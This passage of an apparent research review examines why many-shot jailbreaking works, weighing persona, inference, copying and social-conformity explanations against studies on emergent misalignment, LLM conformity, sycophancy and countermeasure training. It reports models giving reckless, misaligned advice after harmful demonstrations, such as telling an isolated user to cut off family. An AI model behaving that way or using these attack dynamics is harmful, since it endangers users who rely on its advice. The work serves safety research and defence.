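In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model playing a character also takes on the character's view of the world. They used the same kind of prompt, with up to 32 biographical facts, to get Llama 3.3 70B to play figures such as Charles Darwin. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. They then applied the probe to claims now known to be false that the figure would have believed, such as that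 light travels through an invisible ether.

Biographical prompts changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe. Claims the person described would have believed scored higher than comparable falsehoods he would have rejected, but the gap was fairly small. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be measuring how plausible a statement sounds. If it does measure something like belief, a model given a persona by its prompt is closer to acting out that persona than to adopting its beliefs.

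That is consistent with the persona account, which is about characters that a network plays, and a harmful answer given in character is still harmful. But it does affect what to expect after the demonstrations end, because a performance might be easier to interrupt than a changed view of the world. Sturgeon and colleagues did not, however, test demonstrations of harmful compliance.

### Does bad advice spread to other subjects?

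Fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025 Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that the effect grew when they instructed the model to prioritise the context.

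In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what such a prompt needs to contain. They gave models eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports and then asked 64 other questions. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the examples raised the rate of misaligned answers by about 30 percentage points compared with a prompt that presented the same advice as documents to consult.

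Nearly half of the 64 questions touched on money, physical risk, medical safety, illegal acts or acutely vulnerable people, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other 35. The model still gave misaligned answers to 28.6% of them after the financial advice and 31.4% after the sports advice, compared with about 1% after the documents. For example, when a user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model advised them to cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

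The persona account predicts this spillover, which appeared in a recent model after only eight examples. But the effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, at about 11 points with financial advice. Kimi K2.5 showed a slight effect with examples of false beliefs and almost none with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, although Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each of these three, so they could have missed a rate of a few per cent.

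The layout of the prompt mattered as much as the advice in it. The table shows how often Gemini gave misaligned answers when Liu and colleagues presented the same eight pieces of financial advice in different ways.

| Presentation | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with a space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
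| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to imitate them | 68.0% |

The model became reckless only when the prompt presented the reckless advice as behaviour to continue. This fits the persona account, since advice quoted from a stranger isn't evidence about the assistant's own character. As Liu and colleagues concede, it also fits ordinary instruction following, because a model told to imitate bad advice will give bad advice.

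The log of an assistant's answers is harder for the persona account to explain. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues placed eight harmful answers in real assistant turns, as a many-shot jailbreak does. When the prompt didn't ask them to continue the pattern, Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers to other questions less than 5% of the time. If a model inferred its character from its own apparent past, eight reckless replies should have had more effect. The effect might appear with the far larger number of demonstrations in many-shot prompts, but nobody has shown that it does.

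Liu and colleagues also replaced the examples with a description of a misaligned persona. On the financial version of the test, the description produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for eight demonstrations. It also produced more of them on the sports version. If demonstrations worked only by supplying a pattern to copy, a description should have been much weaker. The description may have worked as an instruction, though, and the questions were innocent, so there was no trained refusal to overcome.

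With financial advice, the spillover rate stayed near 40% for two to eight demonstrations, then fell to 27% at 16 and 8% at 64, as Gemini refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaking shows the opposite trend, becoming more effective as examples are added. Liu and colleagues used one set of examples for this test, so the decline might reflect which examples they added rather than how many.

If the decline is real, it is a problem for the simplest persona account, because 64 pieces of reckless advice are better evidence of a reckless adviser than eight are. They may also be better evidence that the adviser is reckless specifically about money, or the long run of bad advice may make it obvious that someone is trying to manipulate the model. Both explanations rely on inference about where the text came from, so they make the persona account depend on the inference account.

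Open models such as Qwen 2.5 72B mostly refused or became incoherent in long prompts, even with up to 128 demonstrations, so they aren't examples of compliance without spillover.

### What fine-tuning adds, and where the character comes apart

Most of the evidence for personas inside the network comes from fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as car maintenance, and it then gave malicious answers on other subjects, such as suggesting bank robbery to a user who wanted quick money. The researchers separated the model's activations into about 2.1 million features, each with its own direction, and looked for those that had become more active after the training. A feature they named the "toxic persona" controlled the behaviour most strongly. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away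 from it suppressed the misalignment.

Marks and colleagues note that this feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. They cite other work in which directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy became more active both after fine-tuning and after examples in a prompt. If the same directions are involved in both cases, the fine-tuning results are also relevant to many-shot jailbreaking.

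Two findings weaken that connection. Liu and colleagues found a direction in GPT-OSS-20B that tracked the combination of harmful advice and a request to continue it. Steering the model away from that direction reduced misaligned answers only modestly and irregularly, about as much as steering with unrelated control directions. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment shifts a truth probe's scores much further than role-play does. In Llama 3.3 70B, training on bad medical advice moved false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities 28% of the way from the probe's "false" level to its "true" level. Training the model to play historical figures moved the figures' false beliefs only 5% of the way. Fine-tuning on harmful data may therefore cause a deeper change than a prompt can.

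Villains in the training text don't fully explain the change either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four open models, and steering with them produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial pairs of requests and answers with the same content did. Perhaps villainous replies to a user are evidence that the Assistant is a villain, while a story about a villain is not. That would match the difference between documents and demonstrations in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

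Other researchers doubt that the result is a single coherent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave harmful answers to many questions. The version trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 97% of the questions.

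Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model may represent harmful behaviour and its description of itself separately, so that training can change one without the other. Their preliminary analysis of the activations supports this. A defender of the character explanation could say that the second group had learned to play a different character, a hypocrite, but this explains the result only after the fact.

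Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters at all. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. Training on secure code also raised the figure, but only to 48%. The models also became less consistent, sometimes giving very different ratings when asked the same question again as the same person. A switch from one intact character to another would not cause this inconsistency.

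All this concerns changes in weights, but the personas that prompts produce may be more coherent. Researchers could check by giving a model a many-shot prompt and then asking it to describe itself, recognise its own answers and repeat its answers to a questionnaire.

### What would refute the account

The clearest evidence against a change of character would be a model that complied with harmful requests after many demonstrations but kept every other trait. Fine-tuning has produced a similarly narrow change. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training four models on well-behaved answers in one domain made them misaligned in a matching domain, with no substantial increase in misalignment elsewhere. If a persona governed all of a model's behaviour, the misalignment should have spread more widely.

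Researchers could look for the same pattern in many-shot jailbreaking by measuring compliance at each prompt length, along with honesty, attitudes to other people, self-description and advice on harmless subjects. They would need to record beforehand which of these they expect to change if the model takes on the demonstrated character. They would also compare the results with those from control prompts of the same length containing harmless demonstrations, because long prompts may alter behaviour on their own.

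If one persona is responsible for the jailbreak, its traits should appear at roughly related points on the curve, and steering the model towards the Assistant should delay all of them. If compliance rose long before the other traits appeared, or if steering returned those traits to normal but left compliance unchanged, the persona would at most accompany the jailbreak, not cause it.

A positive result would also be ambiguous, because a model that gave bad advice about everything might have inferred a broad task, such as giving the worst possible answer, without adopting a character. Changes in traits that no such task requires would be better evidence. A model that had taken on the character of a particular sort of person should also change in its tastes, its manner of speaking and how it describes its life, even though none of these appeared in the demonstrations.

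## Do language models yield to social pressure?

On the social account, a model complies with a harmful request because it has something like a motive to fit in or to please. Researchers have tested whether language models conform to groups, mostly using designs borrowed from experiments on people. Those older experiments showed how often people follow a group, and researchers then had to work out why.

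### Why people follow a wrong majority

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real participant. The others had agreed beforehand to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 real participants accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

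Asch then varied the number of people who opposed the participant.

| Opponents | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 4 | 35.1% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

Three opponents had nearly the full effect, and fifteen had no more effect than three. Adding an ally made a bigger difference than adding opponents. When one other person gave the right answer, participants gave wrong answers only a quarter as often. Some participants agreed with the majority even when a seven-inch difference between the lines made the error more obvious.

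In interviews afterwards, some participants who had yielded said they had decided the group was right. Others thought that disagreeing revealed a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide, and a few said they hadn't wanted to spoil the results. The same wrong answer could therefore come from a changed belief or from concern about how disagreeing would look.

### Evidence and approval

Deutsch and Gerard named these two causes the same year in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence leads a person to "accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to meet other people's expectations, perhaps by saying something the person doesn't believe.

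Deutsch and Gerard ran variants of Asch's task with 101 students, each facing three apparent opponents. Participants did the 18 trials twice, and in 24 of the 36 they had a chance to repeat the group's error. In the anonymous version, they sat behind partitions, pressed a button to answer, and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. In some versions, they also wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's.

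| Situation | Average errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, after writing down an answer and erasing it | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, after writing down an answer on a signed sheet | 1.38 |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat others' judgments as evidence even when they have no one to impress. But some participants had not realised they were anonymous, so a more convincing setup might have reduced errors further.

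The prize more than doubled the errors, even though every error counted against the group. Seven of the 15 participants who could win it mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and nobody in the ordinary anonymous version did. This is good evidence of normative influence, but a prize for accuracy also gives people a reason to think the others are trying hard, and so to trust their answers more.

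Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues separated the two influences more cleanly in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (2022) by telling people that some of their partners were computers. The 60 participants watched a series of dots, marked where the first one had appeared and rated their confidence. They then saw a partner's estimate. On half the trials they could revise their own estimate, and on the other half they watched the partner revise. Each participant had two partners described as human and two described as computers, but software produced all four partners' answers. One partner of each kind revised its estimates a long way towards the participant's, and the other hardly changed them.

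Participants moved further towards a partner's estimate when they were unsure of their own, whether they thought the partner was a human or a computer. They also moved further towards a human partner who had just moved towards them, but they didn't reciprocate in this way with computers. They didn't rate the flexible human partner as more accurate than the stubborn one, so the reciprocity is unlikely to be due to treating the flexible partner's estimates as better evidence.

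Twenty of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in changing one's mind, tracked confidence with both kinds of partner. It reflected the partner's earlier flexibility only when the partner seemed human. Two regions that people use to think about other minds tracked how far a human partner had moved. So normative influence seems to involve additional processing, although both influences reach the same region. The scans were too coarse to show whether both involve the same cells in that region. The reciprocity signal appeared only in regions the researchers had chosen in advance and did not appear in a search of the whole brain.

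Informational influence is inference from evidence, so it does not explain many-shot jailbreaking separately from the inference account. If four independent witnesses who are each right 80% of the time all give the same one of two possible answers, their agreement multiplies the odds of that answer by 256, so even someone who was 99% sure of the other answer should change their mind. The inference account applies the same calculation to demonstrations, and it does not involve a desire for approval. Deutsch and Gerard similarly compared informational influence to learning that a reliable measuring instrument disagrees with one's eyes.

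Only normative influence is therefore a rival to the accounts based on in-context learning. An experiment in which a model adopts others' answers supports the social account only if it also shows that approval influences whether the model adopts them.

### What a social motive predicts

If a model conforms to gain acceptance or avoid disapproval, its conformity should depend on the social situation in ways that evidence alone would not explain:

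- It should follow the group more often when others can see its answer.
- It should follow the group more often when somebody will later judge it by that answer.
- People it will work with again should influence it more than strangers it will never meet.
- Members of its own group should influence it more than outsiders who know just as much.
- Its conformity should level off in small groups, as it did among Asch's participants.

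The last prediction is weaker than the others, because evidence can level off too. If people copy one another, the tenth identical answer adds very little evidence to the first three. Some of Asch's participants suspected that the others were following the first speaker.

### A vote about fruit

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested several of these predictions on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They chose a question with no right answer, so that other people's opinions would not help a model to be correct. They asked each model to vote in a meeting of 20 people on whether to display a banana or an apple. In the prompt, the model privately preferred one fruit, and the colleagues it had consulted all preferred the other.

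Bito and colleagues told the model either that the ballot was secret or that it was named and everyone would see each vote. The prompts were otherwise identical. They ran each condition 120 times and counted how often the model voted with its colleagues. They made similar comparisons for other features of the situation.

| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | 4 of 6 |
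| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The colleagues will keep working together | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues have seen the room | 5 of 6 |
| The speaker won support in earlier meetings | 4 of 6 |
| The speaker wears the same colour shirt as someone influential | 3 of 6 |

GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review, so up to five models showed some normative effect. The smaller Llama model did not respond to either, or to being told that its colleagues had seen the room. The larger Llama model already voted with its colleagues every time in the named ballot, so a continuing relationship could not increase its conformity.

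The named ballot is a good test because making the vote public gives no information about which fruit would look better. A model that used its colleagues' opinions only as evidence should have voted the same way in both versions, so the result is difficult to explain as informational influence.

The 120 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Five of the models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at such low settings a model gives nearly the same answer every time it reads the same prompt. The repetitions show that the answer is stable, but they give little evidence about whether the effect would survive different wording. Each comparison also depends on one pair of sentences. A better test would use dozens of ways of saying that a ballot is public, and many questions about things other than fruit.

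The prompt also assigned the models their "private preference", so a model that changed its vote gave up only an opinion that the experimenter had written for it.

Bito et al. then looked for separate mechanisms inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the activations just before the model began its answer, and subtracted those for the secret ballot from those for the named one. They did the same with the sentences about whether the colleagues had seen the room. In each layer, they compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose quickly in the last five layers. They suggest that the model may represent normative and informational conformity differently in its early layers.

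The comparison does not support this. One direction reflects a change from a sentence about secrecy to one about publicity, and the other reflects a change in what the colleagues know about a room. The sentences differ in wording, meaning and position in the prompt, so they should shift the activations differently even in a model that has no motives. The rise near the end is also unsurprising, since both changes lead to the same choice between two fruits.

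Researchers could add a simple control by comparing how these influences shift the model's activations. The two kinds of influence would be easier to tell apart if the named ballot, the performance review and the continuing relationship all shifted the activations in one direction, and several different reasons to trust the colleagues shifted them in another. Researchers could then steer the model along the first direction during a secret ballot to see whether it conformed more.

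### Own group and other group

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tests whether a model's conformity depends on who the other participants are. The researchers gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as line lengths, science and logical deduction, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the prompt did not mention groups, models switched from the answer they had chosen alone to the others' wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

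They then labelled the participants, as AI assistants or humans in one version and as members of different model families in another. In both, they told each model the truth about its own identity so that it wouldn't be playing a role. A third version assigned the model to Group Blue and the others to Group Blue or Group Green, without explaining the colours. On some questions, one of the other participants gave the correct answer, like the ally in Asch's experiment. The table gives the averages over all three versions.

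| Group giving the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The effect was largest for the least informative labels, which were colours that gave no information about who was likely to be right. The models adopted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from Group Blue, but only 4.2% of the time when the same answer came from Group Green. If the models conformed only in response to evidence, the labels should have made no difference. This is probably the best evidence that language models have something like a social disposition.

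Soffer and colleagues report that people in a 1990 experiment showed the same pattern much more strongly. The participants conformed 32% of the time when there were no groups, 58% when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from the other group. People conform less when an ally gives the correct answer, but in these models an ally from the majority's own group made no significant difference. When the wrong majority came from the model's group and the ally came from the other one, conformity rose, which a fear of standing alone would not easily explain.

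When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their conformity to a group without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group membership disappeared. Reasoning may have made the models more confident in the right answer, which would reduce either kind of influence. Still, the result suggests that the models' preference for their own group was shallow.

### Which answers will a model accept?

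Most of these experiments used older or smaller models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent ones in October 2026, two each from the GPT-6 family, Claude 5.5 and Google's Gemini. The models had to fill in the missing word in ten sentences, a task that suits a text predictor.

They first asked each model to complete each sentence 100 times, with a temperature of 1 so that its answers could vary, to see which words it favoured. They then asked it to choose from four words, only two of which really competed. Finally, they repeated the choice after listing the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 other "participants", who had all picked whichever of the two competing words the model chose less often on its own.

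When both words were among those the model chose most often by itself, one other participant choosing the less common word raised its share by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. When the other participants chose a word the model had never written by itself, the effect depended on the word's meaning. Ten participants shifted the model's answers by 30 points towards a word very close in meaning to its first choice, by 24 points towards a somewhat similar word, and not at all towards a word with a very different meaning.

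For example, one sentence described a surgeon during a chaotic operation. Given a choice between "composed" and "calm", GPT-6 Luna picked "calm" 18% of the time on its own, 58% of the time after one participant had picked it, and 90% after ten had. It never said that the surgeon remained "hysterical", no matter how many participants did.

If a group's influence multiplies the odds of an answer, the same influence can greatly raise the probability of a plausible answer while having no detectable effect on an implausible one. In the surgeon example, ten participants multiplied the odds of "calm" by about 41. If the chance of "hysterical" were initially 1 in 100,000, the same multiplication would raise it to about 1 in 2,400, and 100 trials would almost certainly miss that. This is true whether the influence comes from evidence or from a wish to agree. So we should be cautious about concluding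 that models, unlike the Asch participants who denied a difference of seven inches, follow a group only when its answer is reasonable.

The effect also levelled off, on average growing until there were five other participants and then changing by less than 3 points between five and ten. In some cases it fell. GPT-6 Sol's use of "indiscriminate" in place of "wanton" rose by 64 points with two participants but by only 29 with ten. Some words had already reached 100%, which explains part of the levelling. But the words that the models had not favoured still had plenty of room to rise, so this ceiling can't explain all of it.

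The levelling off at five resembles Asch's result, but nothing in these prompts suggested that the other participants would see the model's answer or that anyone would judge it. Each trial was a new conversation with a single message. A motive to win approval should have little effect there, yet the shifts were large. If the model treated the other participants' answers as partly redundant evidence, that would explain both the size of the shifts and the levelling off.

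Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use "informational" for words the model had favoured and "normative" for words it had not, but say they do so "not to claim that a model experiences social pressure". Their labels don't match the original definitions very well. Evidence may lead a model to adopt an answer it had not favoured, and that would still be informational influence.

### Groups with a track record

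Trust in a group should depend on how often it has been right. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested this with 3,299 reasoning questions and six other participants. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly on its own switched to a wrong answer after seeing the group's answers. Their 11 models date from before 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the design is still useful. The averages below come from the largest model in each of five families.

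| What the group did | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer, with no earlier rounds | 23.5% |
| Gave correct answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one | 31.3% |
| Gave wrong answers in earlier rounds, then a correct one | 47.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all of these figures conformity rates, but in the last row the models did the opposite of conforming, rejecting the group's answer when it was right. The pattern makes more sense if the models were learning how reliable the group was and, after it gave several wrong answers, began to treat its agreement as a sign that an answer was wrong. They gave that sign too much weight, since they could solve these questions without help.

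Nobody had told the models whether the earlier answers were correct, so they either inferred this or responded to a simpler pattern in the conversation. Either way, they used the earlier rounds as examples, as in other in-context learning. A model with only a motive to conform would have agreed with the group in the last round, when the group was right.

Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain answers they had changed under the others' influence. The explanations acknowledged that influence in 160 of 254 cases for Llama 3 70B and 7 of 260 for Qwen2 72B. Asking a model why it conformed is therefore not a reliable way to discover its motive.

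### More influence than the evidence justifies

Some researchers calculate how far the evidence should move a model, then look for social influence in the gap between that and how far it actually moves. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) applies a modified version of Bayes' rule to information cascades, in which people weigh a private clue against earlier choices by others. It reports that the balance between informational and normative influence changes with the reliability of the information. *BASIL* (2025) uses a similar approach to separate sycophancy, meaning overly agreeable or flattering behaviour, from rational updating on what a user says.

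This improves on counting changed answers, but a model can overreact without trying to please anyone. Larger models also become far too confident after a series of coin flips, which involve no social pressure. To show that excessive updating is social, researchers would have to find that models overreact more to people than to an equally reliable instrument, as Mahmoodi and colleagues found with human participants.

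Attempts to train away sycophancy give some support to a non-social explanation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's beliefs more than those beliefs justify as evidence. Reducing it made models less responsive to context in general. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) examines a similar trade-off in groups, between resisting peers who are wrong and accepting correction from peers who are right.

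If a separate wish for approval caused the conformity, it should be possible to remove that wish and leave useful learning from others intact. Existing methods may be too imprecise to do so.

### A social disposition or a predicted character?

The effects of named ballots and coloured groups still need an explanation, and there are two plausible ones.

Training may have given the models a social motive. Post-training often rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like agreement, so a model could have learned a general habit of seeking acceptance that appears whenever a prompt mentions an audience.

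Alternatively, the models may be predicting how a person in the described scene would act. Human writing often shows employees agreeing with their colleagues when the boss is watching, and it includes many accounts of Asch's experiment. A model given a scene with a public vote and a performance review can therefore predict agreement without caring about the review. This explanation is close to the persona account, in which any social motive belongs to the character and can change with the character.

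Bito and colleagues' experiment fits the second explanation well, because the prompt supplied a name, a preference, colleagues and a meeting, as a short story would. Weng and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was more independent when the prompt described it as an independent thinker than when the default prompt called it a helpful assistant. The share of questions it continued to answer correctly, whatever the group's record, rose from 28.6% to 40.0%. A fixed disposition should not depend so much on how the prompt describes the model, although the new prompt also worked as an instruction to resist the group.

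Soffer and colleagues' results are harder to explain as role-play, because the labels in two of their three versions described the models truthfully. But the clearest effect came from the third version, which did assign the models a part by giving them arbitrary colours. The results with allies are a problem for both explanations. That an ally helps people resist group pressure is among the best-known results in social psychology, so a model that predicted human behaviour well should have predicted it. An ally should also have reassured a model that feared disapproval.

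Running the same votes on base models, which have had no post-training to reward them for pleasing people, would help to decide between the two explanations. If named ballots affected base models and finished assistants equally, prediction would be the better explanation. If the effect appeared only after post-training, that would point to a learned disposition. Researchers could also tell an assistant that its character didn't care about other people's opinions, and see whether an audience still affected its votes.

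For now, the simpler explanation of the meeting experiments seems to be that the models were predicting what a character would say, because this assumes only what a text predictor already does. The evidence does not rule out a disposition to conform, and some models may have one while others don't, since GPT-5.1 and the smaller Llama model reacted very differently to the same sentences.

### How these experiments differ from many-shot jailbreaking

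None of these studies tested many-shot jailbreaking, which is very different from what they did test. In the conformity experiments, other participants answer the same question the model is about to answer. A many-shot prompt has no group, and none of its demonstrations answers the final request.

The conformity experiments also measure a choice between harmless options, such as two fruits or two adjectives. Post-training has not taught the models to refuse either option. A slight preference for agreement might change a model's choice of fruit but have no effect on a firmly trained refusal.

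Conformity in the frontier models also had almost stopped growing at five other participants, whereas compliance in Claude 2.0 was still rising after 205 demonstrations. This is evidence against the idea that the demonstrations act as a crowd whose approval the model seeks, since a social effect like those seen so far should have levelled off much earlier. It isn't conclusive, because the two sets of experiments used different models and tasks.

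The human research closest to many-shot jailbreaking may be the work on people's commitment to their own earlier answers. Deutsch and Gerard counted a person's expectations of themselves as a source of normative influence, and signing an answer made their participants much less willing to change it. Participants who began with the harder version of the task, judging the lines from memory, also followed the group more often throughout, as though giving in once made it easier to do so again. But a model could continue a long record of compliance by inference, by copying or by staying in character. None of the conformity experiments varied who would see or judge the next reply after such a record.

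## What do attempts to prevent the effect reveal about its cause?

Each way of preventing many-shot jailbreaking interferes with a different part of the process, so its success or failure is a clue to the cause. Training might make a model more reluctant to comply at the outset, or it might weaken the effect of each demonstration. Text added to the prompt might work as further evidence, as an instruction, or as a more recent pattern to copy. Nearly all the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates describe older models, but the differences in how well the countermeasures worked still need explaining.

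### Training that only raised the intercept

In 2024 Anthropic measured the many-shot curve at several points during ordinary post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept of the power law, but neither reduced the exponent. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer at the start, though further demonstrations still raised that likelihood as fast as before.

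Reinforcement learning can make all of a model's probabilities more extreme, which might have raised the intercept without changing the model's attitude to harm. Anil and colleagues checked this by rescaling Claude 2.0's probabilities. The intercept moved, but much less than it had risen during reinforcement learning.

The researchers then trained against the attack itself. In the supervised version, the model saw prompts with up to 10 demonstrations, always followed by a harmless answer, and they tested it with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family wrote its own answers to such prompts and lost reward for harmful ones. Both methods raised the intercept but had little effect on the exponent or the floor of the curve.

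After enough supervised training, demonstrations of good behaviour no longer made good answers more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers by default. Demonstrations of harmful behaviour still made harmful answers more likely.

It looks as if training changed the prior and left learning intact. In the earlier example, the prior odds of a complying source are 1 to 10,000, the first demonstration doubles them, and the evidence grows as the square root of the number of demonstrations. The table shows how many demonstrations it takes to reach even odds if training changes one thing at a time.

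| Change | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| None | 177 |
| Prior odds cut tenfold | 276 |
| Evidence from each demonstration halved | 707 |
| α raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | about 31,000 |

If the prior odds are cut tenfold, an attacker needs about a hundred more demonstrations, which is little protection given how fast context windows have grown. Anil and colleagues cite a more general 2023 proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model performs Bayesian inference over its prompt, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behaviour it is capable of.

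The match with a changed prior is only approximate, though. In the example, the negative log-likelihood of compliance falls from 8.5 after one demonstration to 3.7 after 64. With the lower prior, it falls from 10.8 to 6.0. Both drops are 4.8, but the second is a smaller proportion of its starting score, so a power law fitted to the second curve would have a smaller exponent. Changing only the prior should therefore flatten the line slightly. Anil and colleagues saw no flattening, but they could easily have missed such a small difference, because their scores covered whole answers and ran into the hundreds, and the demonstrations lowered them by only a modest fraction.

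The copying account explains the result about equally well, as the toy model with one averaging head showed. A social motive explains it less well. The reinforcement learning penalised compliance in exactly this situation, so a model that complied to win approval should have learned that these demonstrations were a bad guide to what wins approval. Instead, it became more reluctant to comply in general but remained just as responsive to each demonstration.

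### Separating the prior from what the model knows

Arora and colleagues used the separate terms of their law to ask whether post-training lowers a model's prior for a behaviour or partly removes the model's ability to produce it.

Researchers trained small networks on five artificial sources of text, fine-tuned them on just one, then used demonstrations to try to bring back the other four. This is a harmless version of many-shot jailbreaking in which the researchers know the true prior.

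Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the networks' prior over the sources. As the researchers added training data, the prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured source, and larger networks needed more data before it shifted. Longer training also reduced the networks' knowledge of the other sources.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did more damage. It trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Here the better output came from the favoured source and the worse one from one of the others. DPO impaired the networks' knowledge of all five sources, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards only the gap between the two probabilities, which can widen even when both fall, as long as the worse output's probability falls further.

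The distinction between prior and knowledge is less secure after post-training because the Bayesian law fits the curve less well, which makes its constants a less reliable guide to what has changed. The law's typical error rose from about 3% on the original networks to 7% after supervised fine-tuning and 9% after DPO. The fit of the rival laws worsened in the same way.

Still, the difference between the two methods fits Dai and Patel's results with OLMo, whose response to harmless demonstrations changed after preference training.

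Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, running 50 many-shot prompts per task on each version. The tuned model had lower estimated priors for answering harmful requests and for matching three undesirable personalities, but with enough demonstrations the estimated posterior still approached certainty. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the tasks, perhaps because it used so little computation compared with pre-training.

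This agrees with Anthropic's result, but it comes from only one pair of models and one equation. On a noisy curve, a lower prior is hard to distinguish from a lower efficiency coefficient because both delay compliance.

### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery did change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot prompts ending in a refusal or a polite answer. Half of these prompts used the model's standard speaker labels for the invented dialogue, and the other half put the dialogue inside a single user message with made-up labels. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

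The table shows the slope of the line on logarithmic axes for prompts with made-up labels. A negative slope means demonstrations make bad answers more likely, and a slope of zero means they have no effect.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, second set | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, third set | −0.007 | +0.001 |
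| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 |

The model's actual answers improved too. With standard labels and the longest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 56% of answers to the first set appropriate before training and 98% after. On insults, the figure rose from 4% to 100%.

The intercepts changed little, so a lower prior alone would not explain these results. The training seems to have reduced the effect of each demonstration, which Anil and colleagues had failed to do.

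Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the examples with made-up labels. They report that without these examples, the training did not generalise beyond the cases it covered. If they are right, the model had to learn something about invented dialogues in general and could not rely on a particular format.

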